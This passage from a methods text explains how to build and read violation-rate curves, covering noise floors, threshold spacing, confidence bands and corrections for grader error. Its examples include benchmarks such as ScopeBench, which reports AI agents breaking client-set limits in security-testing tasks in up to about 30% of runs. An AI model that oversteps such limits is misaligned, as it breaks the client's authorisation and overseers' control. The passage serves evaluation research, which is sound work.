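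The repeats should cover the same period as the main test. Yang and Wang gave models 30 problems that they had made impossible, to see how many each would reject. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs, but only 12 in a new run about a day later with the same prompts. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its results normally vary more than the first three runs showed.

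When comparing two sets of repeats, it also helps to try more than one pairing, because a single pairing can hide the noise. *Beyond Leaderboards* describes five pairs of runs in which the two runs always differed by exactly 2.86 percentage points. Pairing the same runs differently gave differences that varied by up to 5.71 points.

Repeating identical prompts does not capture every kind of noise. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), rerunning the same prompts changed the outcome at least once in only 0.7% to 2.7% of cases, depending on the model. Rewording the prompts without changing the request had a much larger effect, about 58 times as large for one model by the audit's measure of spread. If the evaluator picked one wording arbitrarily, the noise floor should also include the variation between wordings, unless the test is meant to measure the effect of paraphrasing.

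Whether to treat a system's randomness as noise depends on the user. Someone who will ask once and act on the answer is exposed to the full error, whatever its cause. Fluri and colleagues think it is fair to count random answers as inconsistent when the stakes are high. Errors by the grader or in the labels are never caused by the system.

Random variation also affects the violation rate itself. In *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within what they are authorised to do, the pass rate in a single run differed from the five-run average by a mean of 3.0 percentage points. This variation is a reason to put a confidence interval around the curve, but not to change the strict end of the threshold range.

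### A threshold below the noise

Díaz-Báñez and Medrán-Navarro (2026), in *Algorithms for Detecting Shape Defects in Concentrated Solar Power Plant Components*, give an example of a threshold that was too strict for the measurements. They simulated laser scans of solar collectors, long mirrors whose cross-section should be a parabola. They measured error as the width of the narrowest band that contains every scanned point, where the band's edges are two identical parabolas, one directly above the other. Scanner noise scatters the points, so the band's width is above zero even for a perfect mirror.

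They first derived a threshold from theory. Each scan had about 83,000 points, and the noise had a standard deviation of 3 mm. With that many independent, normally distributed errors, the expected distance between the highest and the lowest is 8.72 standard deviations, or 26.17 mm. They then measured 150 simulated collectors with no defect. The distance averaged 29.10 mm and exceeded the 26.17 mm threshold in 149 of the 150.

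The theory assumed that the errors at different points were independent and equally large. In the simulation, the effect of the noise depended on the angle of the laser and the slope of the mirror. To imitate normal installation, each panel also had a slight tilt, which moved all of its points together.

The threshold would have been too low even if these assumptions had held. It was the average width that noise alone produces, so roughly half of all sound collectors would have exceeded it. A noise floor should be near the top of the range of widths that noise produces.

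Díaz-Báñez and Medrán-Navarro replaced it with 31.67 mm, the 95th percentile of the widths of the defect-free collectors. This threshold rejects about 5% of defect-free collectors by construction, so a fair test would need new collectors. It caught every defect of 21 mm or more, but only 40% of the collectors with a panel tilted by 8 mm and 10% of those with an 8 mm dent.

The noise floor applies only to the set-up in which the evaluator measured it. In another of their simulations, the scanner noise stayed the same, but the average width rose from 21.24 mm for scans of 5,000 points to 26.50 mm for scans of 150,000, because more points give more chances of an extreme error. For the same reason, an evaluator who takes the worst of four answers in the main test should not estimate the noise from only two repeats.

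### Setting the lenient end

Some errors have a maximum size. Two probabilities, for example, cannot differ by more than 1, so there is no reason to use a threshold above 1. The useful range often ends well below the maximum, because a method with no skill starts to pass.

Yeadon and colleagues examined this in their test of finding the first false step. The error size here is the number of steps between the model's choice and the reference label, and failing to flag a faulty solution counts as a violation at every threshold. They compared eight models with a random method that flags the same solutions but picks the step by chance. These are the average results when the models did not have the reference answer to the physics problem:

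| | Exact step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 26.1% | 37.2% |
| Random choice of step | about 8% | about 21% |

Allowing a miss of one step raised the models' success rate by 11.1 percentage points, but it raised the random method's by 13.6. The extra successes are therefore no evidence that the models were nearly right. Yeadon and colleagues corrected for chance with a skill score,

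(L − L_chance) / (1 − L_chance),

where L is the share of faulty solutions in which the model found the step and L_chance is the share for the random method. The score is 0 for a model that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.199 for the exact step and 0.201 within one step.

The random method improves quickly as the threshold grows. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the first error is equally likely to be in any of them. A random choice is exactly right 10% of the time, within one step 28% of the time and within four steps 70% of the time. If the range of thresholds extended to nine steps, every choice would pass at the largest threshold.

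The trivial method depends on the task. For delivery times, it could predict the average time for every delivery. An evaluator can plot its curve next to the system's and end the sweep where the gap between them becomes too small to matter. This cutoff does not work if the trivial method does well even at strict thresholds, as the dummy model in Feng's coherence tests did. The evaluator then needs a second measure, such as accuracy.

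Known applications also help set both ends of the range. If the courier company's strictest customer needs predictions within 2 minutes and its most relaxed within 10, a sweep from 1 to 20 minutes covers both and leaves room for unforeseen customers. For speech transcripts, performance on the tasks that Shapira, Chazan and Cohen tested began to decline at word error rates between 5% and 71%, depending on the task, so a sweep should cover at least that range. If the strictest application's threshold is below the noise floor, the evaluator needs better measurements and should say that the present ones are not precise enough to show whether the system is good enough for that application.

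### Spacing the thresholds

The simplest way to avoid choosing a spacing is to plot the full curve, with a step at every recorded error. But a table can include only a limited number of thresholds, and their spacing determines which users will find the table useful.

In one chess experiment, Fluri and colleagues had the engine Leela rate positions before and after rotating or mirroring the board, which should not change the rating. Ratings run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The researchers compared 50,000 randomly generated positions with 50,000 found by a search program designed to maximize the difference between the two ratings.

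| Difference in rating above | Random positions | Searched positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

Equal steps of 0.05 up to 1.0 would give the table 20 rows. Fifteen of them would be above 0.25, where violations are rare, and none would be between 0.05 and 0.1, where the rate for random positions falls from 15.0% to 3.8%. A user who can tolerate an error of 0.07 would know only that the rate is between those two figures. Logarithmic spacing, in which each threshold is a fixed multiple of the one before, puts more thresholds at the strict end. Doubling from 0.05 gives 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, but a user with a threshold of 0.6 would then have only the rates at 0.4 and 0.8 to estimate from.

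Linear spacing suits applications whose needs differ by fixed amounts, and logarithmic spacing suits those whose needs differ by factors. The COCO object detection benchmark uses linear spacing, with ten thresholds for how much a predicted box must overlap the true one, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. GDT_TS, a standard score for predicted protein structures, uses logarithmic spacing and counts the parts of the protein chain that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. Fixed grids make results comparable between papers, but they may not include the threshold that a particular user needs. Both measures also average over their thresholds, so the range and spacing affect the final score.

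A finer grid adds no information once its spacing is smaller than the gaps between possible error values. In Fluri and colleagues' monotonicity check, the error size depends only on the rank order of five forecasts. If no two forecasts are equal, the error can only be a multiple of 0.05, so the violation rate is the same at 0.06 as at 0.09. With such data, thresholds are safest between the possible values, at 0.025, 0.075 and so on, where a tiny rounding error cannot turn a pass into a violation.

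### Choosing the axes

The scale of the horizontal axis has much the same effect as the spacing. When the axis runs from 0.05 to 1.0, the stretch between 0.05 and 0.25 takes up about a fifth of the width on a linear scale and more than half on a logarithmic one. A logarithmic axis cannot show a threshold of zero, so the evaluator has to state separately how many cases had no error.

On a linear vertical axis, the two chess curves appear to meet at zero somewhere past a threshold of 0.25, so a reader would not see that at 0.75 the searched positions produced nine times as many violations as the random ones. The violations at 0.75 are the engine's worst mistakes, so they matter most to some users.

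A logarithmic vertical axis makes the ninefold gap at 0.75 obvious, but it makes the gap at 0.05 look small by comparison, even though that gap is about 3,000 positions out of 50,000 and the one at 0.75 is about 40. It also gives the most space to the part of the curve based on the fewest cases. The rate of 0.01% for random positions comes from about five positions. A logarithmic axis also cannot show a rate of zero, so the curves stop before 1.0.

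If rare, large errors matter, the evaluator should show the curve both ways. Otherwise a linear vertical axis is easier to read.

### When each item has its own tolerance

In some tests, no single threshold suits every item. *DrawScore* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares computer-generated designs of mechanical parts with the correct designs. It sets the tolerance at 0.5% of each part's overall size, so a 200 mm part has a tolerance of 1 mm and a 20 mm part has a tolerance of 0.1 mm.

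An evaluator can still run a sweep by multiplying all the tolerances by a common factor s, which gives the same result as dividing each error by its own margin, as with the questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. If item i has error size E_i and tolerance t_i, the violation rate is

V(s) = the share of items with E_i > s · t_i.

Yang and Wang scored answers to their mechanics problems at 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the original tolerance. No two models changed places between 1 and 5 times the original. Claude Sonnet 5's score changed the most in that range, rising from 13 to 17 out of 25. The exact tolerance therefore matters little to a user who wants to know which model is better, as long as it is no stricter than the original, but it does matter to one who wants to know how often Sonnet 5 is right.

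Yang and Wang's design also suggests where the range should end. Textbook shortcuts give wrong answers to their problems, and they kept a problem only if each of its main shortcuts missed at least one answer by more than 10%. A factor of 10 raises the usual tolerance from 1% to 10% and the widest from 5% to 50%, so someone using the wrong method could start to pass.

Scaling all the tolerances by a common factor suits only users who want them in the same proportions. An engineer who needs a very accurate collapse load but only a rough displacement will not find the right rate on the curve, and would have to apply separate tolerances to the recorded errors. Items that require an exact match, such as naming the way a structure fails, have a tolerance of zero whatever the factor, so errors on them keep the curve above zero. It helps to report these items separately.

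### Fixing the range before seeing the results

An evaluator who has seen the results can choose a range that favours one system. For example, the first courier product has fewer violations than its competitor at thresholds below 5 minutes and more between 6 and 40 minutes. A chart that stops at 5 minutes makes the first product look better, and a chart that starts there makes it look worse, though both are accurate. Evaluators can do this without intending to mislead, because it is natural to zoom in on the interesting part of a curve.

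The evaluator can estimate the noise floor and the trivial method's curve from a pilot. Yeadon and colleagues, for example, developed their labelling rules on nine questions that they left out of the main study. After the pilot, the evaluator can write down both ends of the range, the spacing, the axes and the trivial method before running the main test. If the largest error is hard to predict, the evaluator can replace the fixed lenient end with a rule such as "continue until the violation rate falls below 1%".

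If the results show that the range was a poor choice, the evaluator can add thresholds, but should keep the original range in the report and mark the new thresholds as added after the results were known. Yang and Wang do this with their statistical tests, labelling an analysis exploratory if they defined it after reading the models' replies.

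## Stating the uncertainty along the curve

A violation rate measured on a sample of cases differs by chance from the system's rate over all such cases. Where violations are common, a few hundred cases give a fair idea of the true rate. At lenient thresholds the estimate may depend on two or three cases, and the curve alone does not show this.

### One threshold at a time

Suppose the courier company tests its software on 1,000 deliveries, and 40 predictions miss by more than ten minutes. If the deliveries are independent and the evaluator chose the ten-minute threshold in advance, the number of violations follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 1,000 tosses of a biased coin. The Wilson interval for k violations in n cases is

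(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from 2.95% to 5.40%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial probabilities, runs from 2.87% to 5.41%. It contains the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests, whatever that rate is. Wilson's coverage is close to 95% on average but falls below it for some rates, so Clopper–Pearson is the safer choice when violations are rare.

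The true violation rate may be above zero even when no violations are observed. If the rate is v, the chance of seeing no violations in n cases is (1 − v)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for v gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. With no violations in 1,000 cases, the limit is about 0.3%. With none in 400,000, it is about 0.00075%, or one case in about 133,000. This one-sided limit suits a user who worries only that the rate is too high. The upper end of the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 3.7/n.

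A better statistical method cannot reduce the number of cases needed by much. Birbil and Chi (2026), in *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, proved that any method using independent random cases needs at least ln(1/(2δ))/(2v) of them to distinguish a violation rate of v from zero with an error probability of at most δ. For a rate of 0.01% and δ = 5%, that is about 11,500 cases, compared with 30,000 under the 3/n rule. Searching for bad cases, as Fluri and colleagues did with chess positions, finds violations faster but does not measure their rate among ordinary cases.

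### Why joining the intervals does not give a band

Each 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so the chance that at least one interval misses grows with the number of thresholds on the curve. If 20 intervals were independent, the chance that all of them contained their true rates would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Intervals along one curve are not independent, because every point comes from the same cases. A delivery that is 40 minutes late counts as a violation at every threshold below 40. For two thresholds with true rates V₁ and V₂, where V₂ is the smaller, the correlation between the measured rates is

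√(V₂(1 − V₁) / (V₁(1 − V₂))).

The correlation is 0.92 between the estimates of violation rates of 40% and 36%, and 0.17 between those of 40% and 2%. The chance that all 20 of the 95% intervals are right is therefore higher than the 36% it would be if the estimates were independent, but still below 95%.

Because the rates at different thresholds are correlated, a few unlucky cases can raise a whole stretch of the curve, so high violation rates at five neighbouring thresholds are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. To judge the drop between two thresholds, the evaluator should count the cases with errors between them. For example, V(5) − V(10) is the share of deliveries with errors above 5 minutes and up to 10, which has its own binomial interval.

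In *Confidence Bands for ROC Curves*, Macskassy, Provost and Littman (2003) joined 95% intervals into bands for a classifier's ROC curve in several ways, then counted how many of 1,000 newly sampled curves stayed inside each band. No band contained close to 95% of the curves, even when tested on the curves used to build it. Macskassy, Provost and Rosset (2005), in *ROC Confidence Bands*, call joining the intervals this way a mistake.

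A single interval is still right for a reader who needs one threshold and chose it without looking at the results. Taffé (2023), in *Use of clinical tolerance limits for assessing agreement*, makes the same distinction for curves of agreement between two medical instruments, with an interval for one point and a simultaneous band for several points or the whole curve.

### A band of constant width

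The simplest valid band extends a fixed distance above and below the measured curve. It relies on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits how far the distribution of a sample is likely to be from the true one. The half-width, as Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2025) give it in *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands*, is

√(ln(2/α) / (2n)),

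where α is 0.05 for a 95% band. Their formula is for the cumulative distribution F, but V is 1 − F, so the same half-width applies. The cases have to be independent and come from one distribution. The errors can have any distribution, and the band holds at every threshold at once.

With 1,000 cases, the band extends 4.3 percentage points either side of the measured rate. At a rate of 50%, this is only modestly wider than the interval for a single threshold, which extends 3.1 points either side. But at the courier's measured rate of 4%, the band runs from zero to 8.3%, while the single-threshold interval runs from about 3% to 5.4%.

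With 400,000 cases, the half-width of the DKW band falls to 0.21 points, which is still large compared with a low violation rate. If 40 of those cases are violations at some lenient threshold, the measured rate is 0.01%, but the band runs from zero to 0.22%, or 22 times the measured rate. Reducing the half-width to 0.01 points would take about 184 million cases. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the same 40 violations is only 0.0071% to 0.0136%. The DKW band is so much wider because it has the same width at every rate, set by the variation at 50%, whereas chance variation in a measured rate is proportional to √(V(1 − V)), which shrinks as violations become rare.

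### Bands for the tail

Other bands narrow where violations are rare. Owen built one in 1995 from a statistical test by Berk and Jones, and Dümbgen and Wellner (2014), in *Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions*, modified it to do better in the middle of the curve. They give the constants for 95% bands with 500 cases, from which these figures follow:

| Band, 500 cases | Upper limit with no violations | Half-width at a rate of 50% |
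|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 6.0% | 6.0 points |
| Owen | 1.1% | 7.5 points |
| Dümbgen and Wellner | 2.2% | 6.6 points |

Owen's band suits a user who cares mainly about rare, large errors, and Dümbgen and Wellner's is a reasonable compromise for a report with unknown readers. Neither band is far from the best possible. Dümbgen and Wellner show that the upper limit of any valid 95% band can fall below 1/n at the lenient end in at most about 14% of tests.

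The Berk–Jones band also has an exact version, which *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation* (2013) describes. The share of all cases with errors at or below the i-th smallest of n measured errors follows a Beta(i, n − i + 1) distribution. The evaluator cuts the same small probability from both ends of each distribution, choosing it so that all n intervals hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

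A simpler method works if the report has a short list of thresholds. With ten thresholds fixed in advance, the evaluator can compute a 99.5% Clopper–Pearson interval at each. The chance that any interval misses the true rate is at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%, however correlated the rates are. For 40 violations in 400,000 cases, the interval widens only to between 0.006% and 0.015%. Because the curve never rises, the ten intervals also limit it between the thresholds. For example, V(7) cannot be above the upper limit for V(5) or below the lower limit for V(10).

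For thresholds above the largest measured error, all these methods can give only an upper limit on the violation rate. Fitting a formula to the tail of the error distribution can give an estimate, but this requires assuming the tail's shape.

### Cases that come in groups

The intervals and bands so far assume that cases are independent, but in many evaluations they are not. JevBench's 12,000 tests, for example, use only 240 texts, so a confusing text can cause violations under many laws at once.

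Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeBench*, measured how often AI agents break the limits that a client sets for a security test, such as "do not create a new account". They gave each agent 30 tasks, with two wordings of the limits and three attempts at each, which gave each agent 180 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 broke the limits in 54 of its runs (30.0%). Treating the runs as independent would give a Wilson interval of 23.8% to 37.1%. Caldwell and colleagues accounted for the grouping by task, and their interval is nearly twice as wide, at 18.3% to 42.8%. The 180 runs contain about as much information as 52 independent runs.

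They used a cluster bootstrap, which imitates a repetition of the study by resampling whole groups. For a band around a violation-rate curve, it works like this:

1. Draw as many groups as the study has, at random and with replacement, and keep all the cases in each.
2. Compute the whole curve from the drawn cases.
3. Record the largest vertical distance between this curve and the original one.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of the recorded distances is the half-width of the band.

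Macskassy, Provost and Rosset used the largest distance in the same way for ROC curves, resampling single cases. Their bands contained the true curve about as often as intended, except with very small samples and some extreme curves. The bootstrap can only reuse the observed cases, so a small sample may lack the variety that a new one would show. This band also has a constant width. Dividing each distance in step 3 by the standard error at that threshold, as Taffé does with agreement curves, makes the band narrower where violations are rare.

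The bootstrap fails when there are no violations, because every resample has none either. The 3/n rule still works if n is the number of groups. If an agent had broken no limits in its 180 runs, using the 30 tasks as n would give an upper bound of about 10%, whereas treating all 180 runs as independent would give 1.7%.

### Comparing two systems on the same cases

When two systems face the same cases, the evaluator should put an interval around the difference in their rates. Suppose system A has 58 violations in 1,000 cases and system B has 40, with both failing on 30 of the same cases. Treating the two samples as unrelated gives a difference of 1.8 points with an interval from −0.1 to 3.7, so the systems might be equally good. But the 30 shared failures do not help distinguish the systems. An interval based on the 28 cases where only A fails and the 10 where only B fails runs from 0.6 to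 3.0 points.

When cases are grouped, the evaluator needs to compute a difference for each group. Caldwell and colleagues did this when they compared each agent's success with and without the client's limits. They took the difference for each of the 30 tasks and based the interval on those 30 differences. The same method works for comparing two agents. To put a band around the difference between two curves, the evaluator can use the cluster bootstrap, drawing the same groups for both systems.

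### What an imperfect grader does to the curve

All of these intervals describe the grader's verdicts, which may be wrong. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of true violations that the grader flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of acceptable cases that it leaves unflagged. The expected share of flagged cases is

q = Se × V + (1 − Sp)(1 − V).

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. A true rate of 50% appears as 45.5%. A true rate of 0.1% appears as 1.1%, eleven times too high, because almost all the flags are false alarms. The measured curve is therefore too low at the strict end and too high at the lenient end, where it levels off at 1%. The bias changes direction at a true rate of (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), or 9% for this grader.

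Solving the equation for V gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

V = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

It breaks down if Se + Sp = 1, since such a grader flags good and bad cases equally often.

Caldwell and colleagues used this correction in *ScopeBench*. They designed each task so that an agent could obtain a secret code only by breaking the limits, so a submitted code proves a violation. An AI judge read the remaining runs. To measure the judge's errors, an expert labelled 100 of those runs without seeing its verdicts. The expert agreed with the judge on 36 of the 50 runs it had flagged and found no violations in the 50 it had not flagged. After weighting for how often the judge flags a run, this gave a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 90.5%.

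Claude Opus 4.8 submitted the code in 17 of its 180 runs, and the judge flagged 37 of the other 163, or 22.7%. The correction reduces that share to (0.227 + 0.905 − 1)/0.905 = 14.6%. Adding the 17 proven violations gives an overall rate of 22.6%, compared with 30.0% before correction. For another model, Trinity Large Thinking, the judge flagged 9.3% of the unproven runs, slightly less than its false-alarm rate of 9.5%, so all of those flags could be false alarms. The formula then gives a negative number, which Caldwell and colleagues replace with zero.

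The corrected rates depend on the accuracy of the audit. It found no violations in 50 unflagged runs, which is compatible with a violation rate of up to 6% among such runs. At 6%, the judge's sensitivity would be about 82%. On an earlier set of 100 runs labelled by five people, the judge's specificity was only 65.4%, mostly because of runs on which the labellers disagreed. With that figure, the correction would remove every unproven violation by Opus 4.8. Caldwell and colleagues sensibly present the corrected rates as a check and keep the uncorrected ones as their main result.

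A confidence interval for a corrected rate should include the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that combines the variation in the test cases with that in the human-labelled cases. In the tail, where violations are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. If an evaluator estimates a specificity of 99% from 500 acceptable cases, and the sensitivity is 90%, a corrected rate near zero is uncertain by about one percentage point either way, however many cases the grader marks. A rate of 0.01% therefore can't be estimated reliably unless people check the flagged cases.

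### Grader errors at different thresholds

Sensitivity and specificity can change along the curve. A grader that estimates error sizes imprecisely makes most of its mistakes on cases close to the threshold, and those cases differ from one threshold to the next.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used AI models to look for faults in benchmarks by reading transcripts of AI agents at work. People and models rated each fault from 0 (no evidence) through 1 (possible) and 2 (clear) to 3 (clear, and affecting the result). These are the results for one kind of fault, in which the agent could find the answer without doing the task:

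| Grader | Lowest rating that counts | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 47% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 54% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 53% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 59% | 77% |

Correcting the whole curve with the Se and Sp estimated at a rating of 2 would leave far too many false alarms at a rating of 1. An evaluator therefore needs human labels at each threshold in the report. Correcting each threshold separately may produce a curve that rises somewhere, which the true curve cannot do. Such a rise is a sign that the estimates of Se and Sp are too imprecise.

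If people check every flagged case, they remove the false alarms, and the only errors left are missed violations. Mohl and colleagues calculated how many clean transcripts would rule out a violation rate of 5% in this case. If the grader misses half of all violations, each transcript has a 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5% chance of producing a confirmed one. The chance of none in n transcripts is 0.975ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 119. If the grader misses nothing, 59 transcripts are enough. In general, the upper limit on the violation rate after n clean transcripts is about 3/(n × Se), where Se is the fraction of violations the grader catches.

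They describe a sensitivity of 50% as a conservative assumption, but some of their graders did worse. In the final test, Sonnet 4.6 found only 17% of the cases in which a broken tool had held the agent back. At that sensitivity, ruling out a 5% rate would take 351 clean transcripts. To measure sensitivity, Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 confirmed violations, which means screening around 1,000 transcripts if one in ten contains one.

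### Choosing a threshold after seeing the curve

An interval for a single threshold is valid only if the choice of threshold did not depend on the results. Suppose two systems have identical true curves and an evaluator tests each on a separate set of 1,000 cases. If the evaluator reports the threshold where the measured curves are furthest apart, the gap will be at least 3.7 points half the time. At a threshold fixed in advance, where both rates are 50%, a gap must reach 4.4 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The largest gap along the curve exceeds 4.4 points in about 29% of such comparisons.

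*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a similar mistake in multiple testing. A scientist tests 100 hypotheses with a procedure that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%, and gets only two discoveries. The scientist then raises the limit to 10% and gets more, but the guarantee no longer holds because it requires the limit to be fixed in advance. The paper proposes bounds that hold for all limits at once.

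Users of a violation-rate curve often have a good reason to choose afterwards. One might want the strictest threshold at which the system fails in no more than 5% of cases. Taking the strictest threshold with a measured rate of 5% leaves no safety margin, and the true rate there will be above 5% about half the time. Several methods add a margin. With 1,000 independent cases, they accept a threshold if it has no more than this many violations:

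| Method | Violations allowed | What the user can choose afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| DKW band | 7 | Threshold and acceptable rate |
| Owen's band | about 28 | Threshold and acceptable rate |
| Learn then Test, Hoeffding | 11 | Threshold |
| Learn then Test, exact binomial | 38 | Threshold |
| Conformal risk control | 49 | Threshold |

A simultaneous 95% band covers every threshold at once, so it remains valid whichever one the user picks. The user can find the strictest threshold at which the band's upper limit is at most 5%, and can later change the 5% to 2%. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) uses DKW bands this way for quantities such as a model's response time, because the target may not be known when the model is tested.

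*Learn then Test* (2021) describes a method that requires the user to fix the acceptable violation rate in advance. For each threshold on a list, the evaluator tests the hypothesis that the true rate is above the acceptable rate, and keeps the thresholds where they can reject that hypothesis after correcting for multiple testing. The method was designed to choose settings for a predictive algorithm, but the same steps work for error thresholds.

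*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a p-value based on Hoeffding's inequality, exp(−2n(a − V̂)²), where a is the acceptable rate and V̂ is a measured rate below it. The exact binomial p-value is less conservative. Because the curve never rises, the evaluator can test from the most lenient threshold to the strictest, using the full 5% significance level each time and stopping at the first failure. The figures in the table are based on this order. The evaluator has to fix the thresholds before seeing the results.

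In **conformal risk control**, the user picks the strictest threshold for which (violations + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the acceptable rate, again fixed in advance. The method needs a loss that is bounded and never rises with the threshold, which is true of violations. The cases need only be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, which is a weaker condition than independence. But the guarantee is also weaker. With an acceptable rate of 5%, the chance of a violation on the next case is at most 5% on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, but the true rate at the chosen threshold is above 5% in nearly half of them. That may be acceptable to a firm that sets thresholds for hundreds of products, but not to a hospital that sets one.

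All of these methods assume that the test cases resemble the ones the user will meet, and none corrects for grader errors. When cases are grouped, the analysis needs either one error size per group, such as the group's largest, or the cluster bootstrap instead of the band.

These bands also do not account for choosing among systems. An evaluator who tests 20 systems on 1,000 cases each and reports only the best one will tend to pick a system that was lucky. Farzaneh and Simeone consider two remedies. The first chooses the system on part of the data and computes the band from the rest, which gives a half-width of 6.1 points for an even split. The second uses all the data for both steps and widens the band using e-values, which are statistics that remain valid after such a choice. Its half-width for one system chosen from 20 is at least 7.0 points. Computing a DKW band for each of the 20 systems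 with α = 0.05/20 is simpler and gives a half-width of 5.8 points. All 20 bands then hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so the one for the chosen system does too.

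## Reading the shape of one curve

A violation-rate curve is steeper at thresholds where more cases have errors of about that size. Its flat and steep stretches can therefore help an evaluator work out what kinds of mistakes a system makes. But most shapes have more than one possible cause, and some come from the measurements rather than the system.

### Slopes and steep falls

If a user raises the tolerance from τ to τ + δ, the violation rate falls by the share of cases with errors between those two values. For a small δ, this is about δ × f(τ), where f(τ) is the density of errors at τ. The slope of the curve is −f(τ), so a small change in tolerance changes the violation rate most where the curve is steepest.

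The second courier product missed by 4 to 6 minutes on all ten deliveries. Its violation rate is 100% at any threshold below 4 minutes, 70% at 4 minutes, 40% at 5 and zero from 6 on. Because the rate falls so steeply between 4 and 6 minutes, a customer who wants predictions good to "about five minutes" has to give a more exact threshold. A rough figure is enough for a customer who can accept errors of about 20 minutes, since the rate is zero at every threshold near 20.

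A steep fall like this one means that most errors are nearly the same size. A common cause is a constant bias, such as software that ignores the time drivers take to park. But a depot clock that runs five minutes fast would produce the same curve even if the predictions were perfect. The signed errors will show whether the misses are all in one direction, but that pattern would fit both explanations. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to check some delivery times against another record.

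### Plateaus

A curve is flat between two thresholds if no case has an error between them. If violations remain beyond the flat stretch, the errors fall into at least two groups, and the height of the flat stretch is the share of cases with the larger errors.

The negation errors that Fluri and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo's forecasts show how a second group of errors can arise. When the model missed the word "not", it gave the negation the same probability p as the event, so the error was |2p − 1|. This is zero for p = 0.5 but 0.8 for p = 0.9 or p = 0.1. Confident forecasts therefore produce errors far larger than the ordinary inconsistencies of a few percentage points.

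Suppose a model misreads a third of the questions, giving errors between 0.7 and 0.8, and has errors below 0.2 on the rest. Its curve falls to 33% by a threshold of 0.2, stays there until 0.7 and reaches zero at 0.8. Making the model's forecasts slightly more consistent would lower the curve at thresholds below 0.2 but leave the plateau unchanged. Real plateaus are rarely this flat, because misreading a question with a forecast of 0.65 gives an error of 0.3, which falls between the two groups of errors.

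A plateau can also be due to chance. If only five cases have errors above 0.2, there will be gaps between them whatever caused the errors. The evaluator has to read the cases beyond the plateau to find out whether they have something in common, as Fluri and colleagues did with GPT-3.5-turbo's negation errors.

They also told the model to write out the opposite question first and consider both together. The share of GPT-3.5-turbo's negation errors above 0.2 fell from 52.6% to 37.1%. This drop is only weak evidence about the cause, because the instruction also helped GPT-4, which had not misread the questions. The instruction also made GPT-3.5-turbo less consistent on paraphrased questions, where the share above 0.2 rose from 30.8% to 41.3%.

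Newer models still have trouble with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim et al., 2026) tested eight models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The six open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it. If forecasts follow the same pattern, misreadings will mostly produce errors near the maximum. But naming any city except Madrid is an odd task, and the paper did not test forecasts.

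An average error does not show whether a second group of errors has grown or all the errors have increased slightly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model trained to forecast events. After training, its average negation error rose by 46% on the betting-profit measure of Paleka and colleagues, although its paraphrasing error fell by 33% and most other checks also improved. The full curves would show whether the violation rate had risen on the plateau, which would suggest more misreadings, or only at the strict thresholds.

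### The chess engine tests

Fluri and colleagues' main tests of the chess engine Leela compared positions that should have the same rating, where the largest possible difference is 2. The engine, which plays far better than any human, used 400 search nodes for each position, a measure of how far it looks ahead. There were four checks:

- Board transformations: if a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board changes nothing. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions at random, applied seven rotations and reflections to each, and took the largest change in rating.
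- Recommended moves: playing the engine's own choice of best move should leave the rating about the same.
- Forced moves: if a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the rating.
- Position mirroring: White takes over Black's position and Black takes over White's, which should not matter to the player whose turn it is.

The last three checks each used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games.

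| Difference in rating above | Board transformations | Recommended moves | Forced moves | Position mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20.2% | 19.5% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 6.1% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.07% |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.09% | 0.03% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.75 | 0.02% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |
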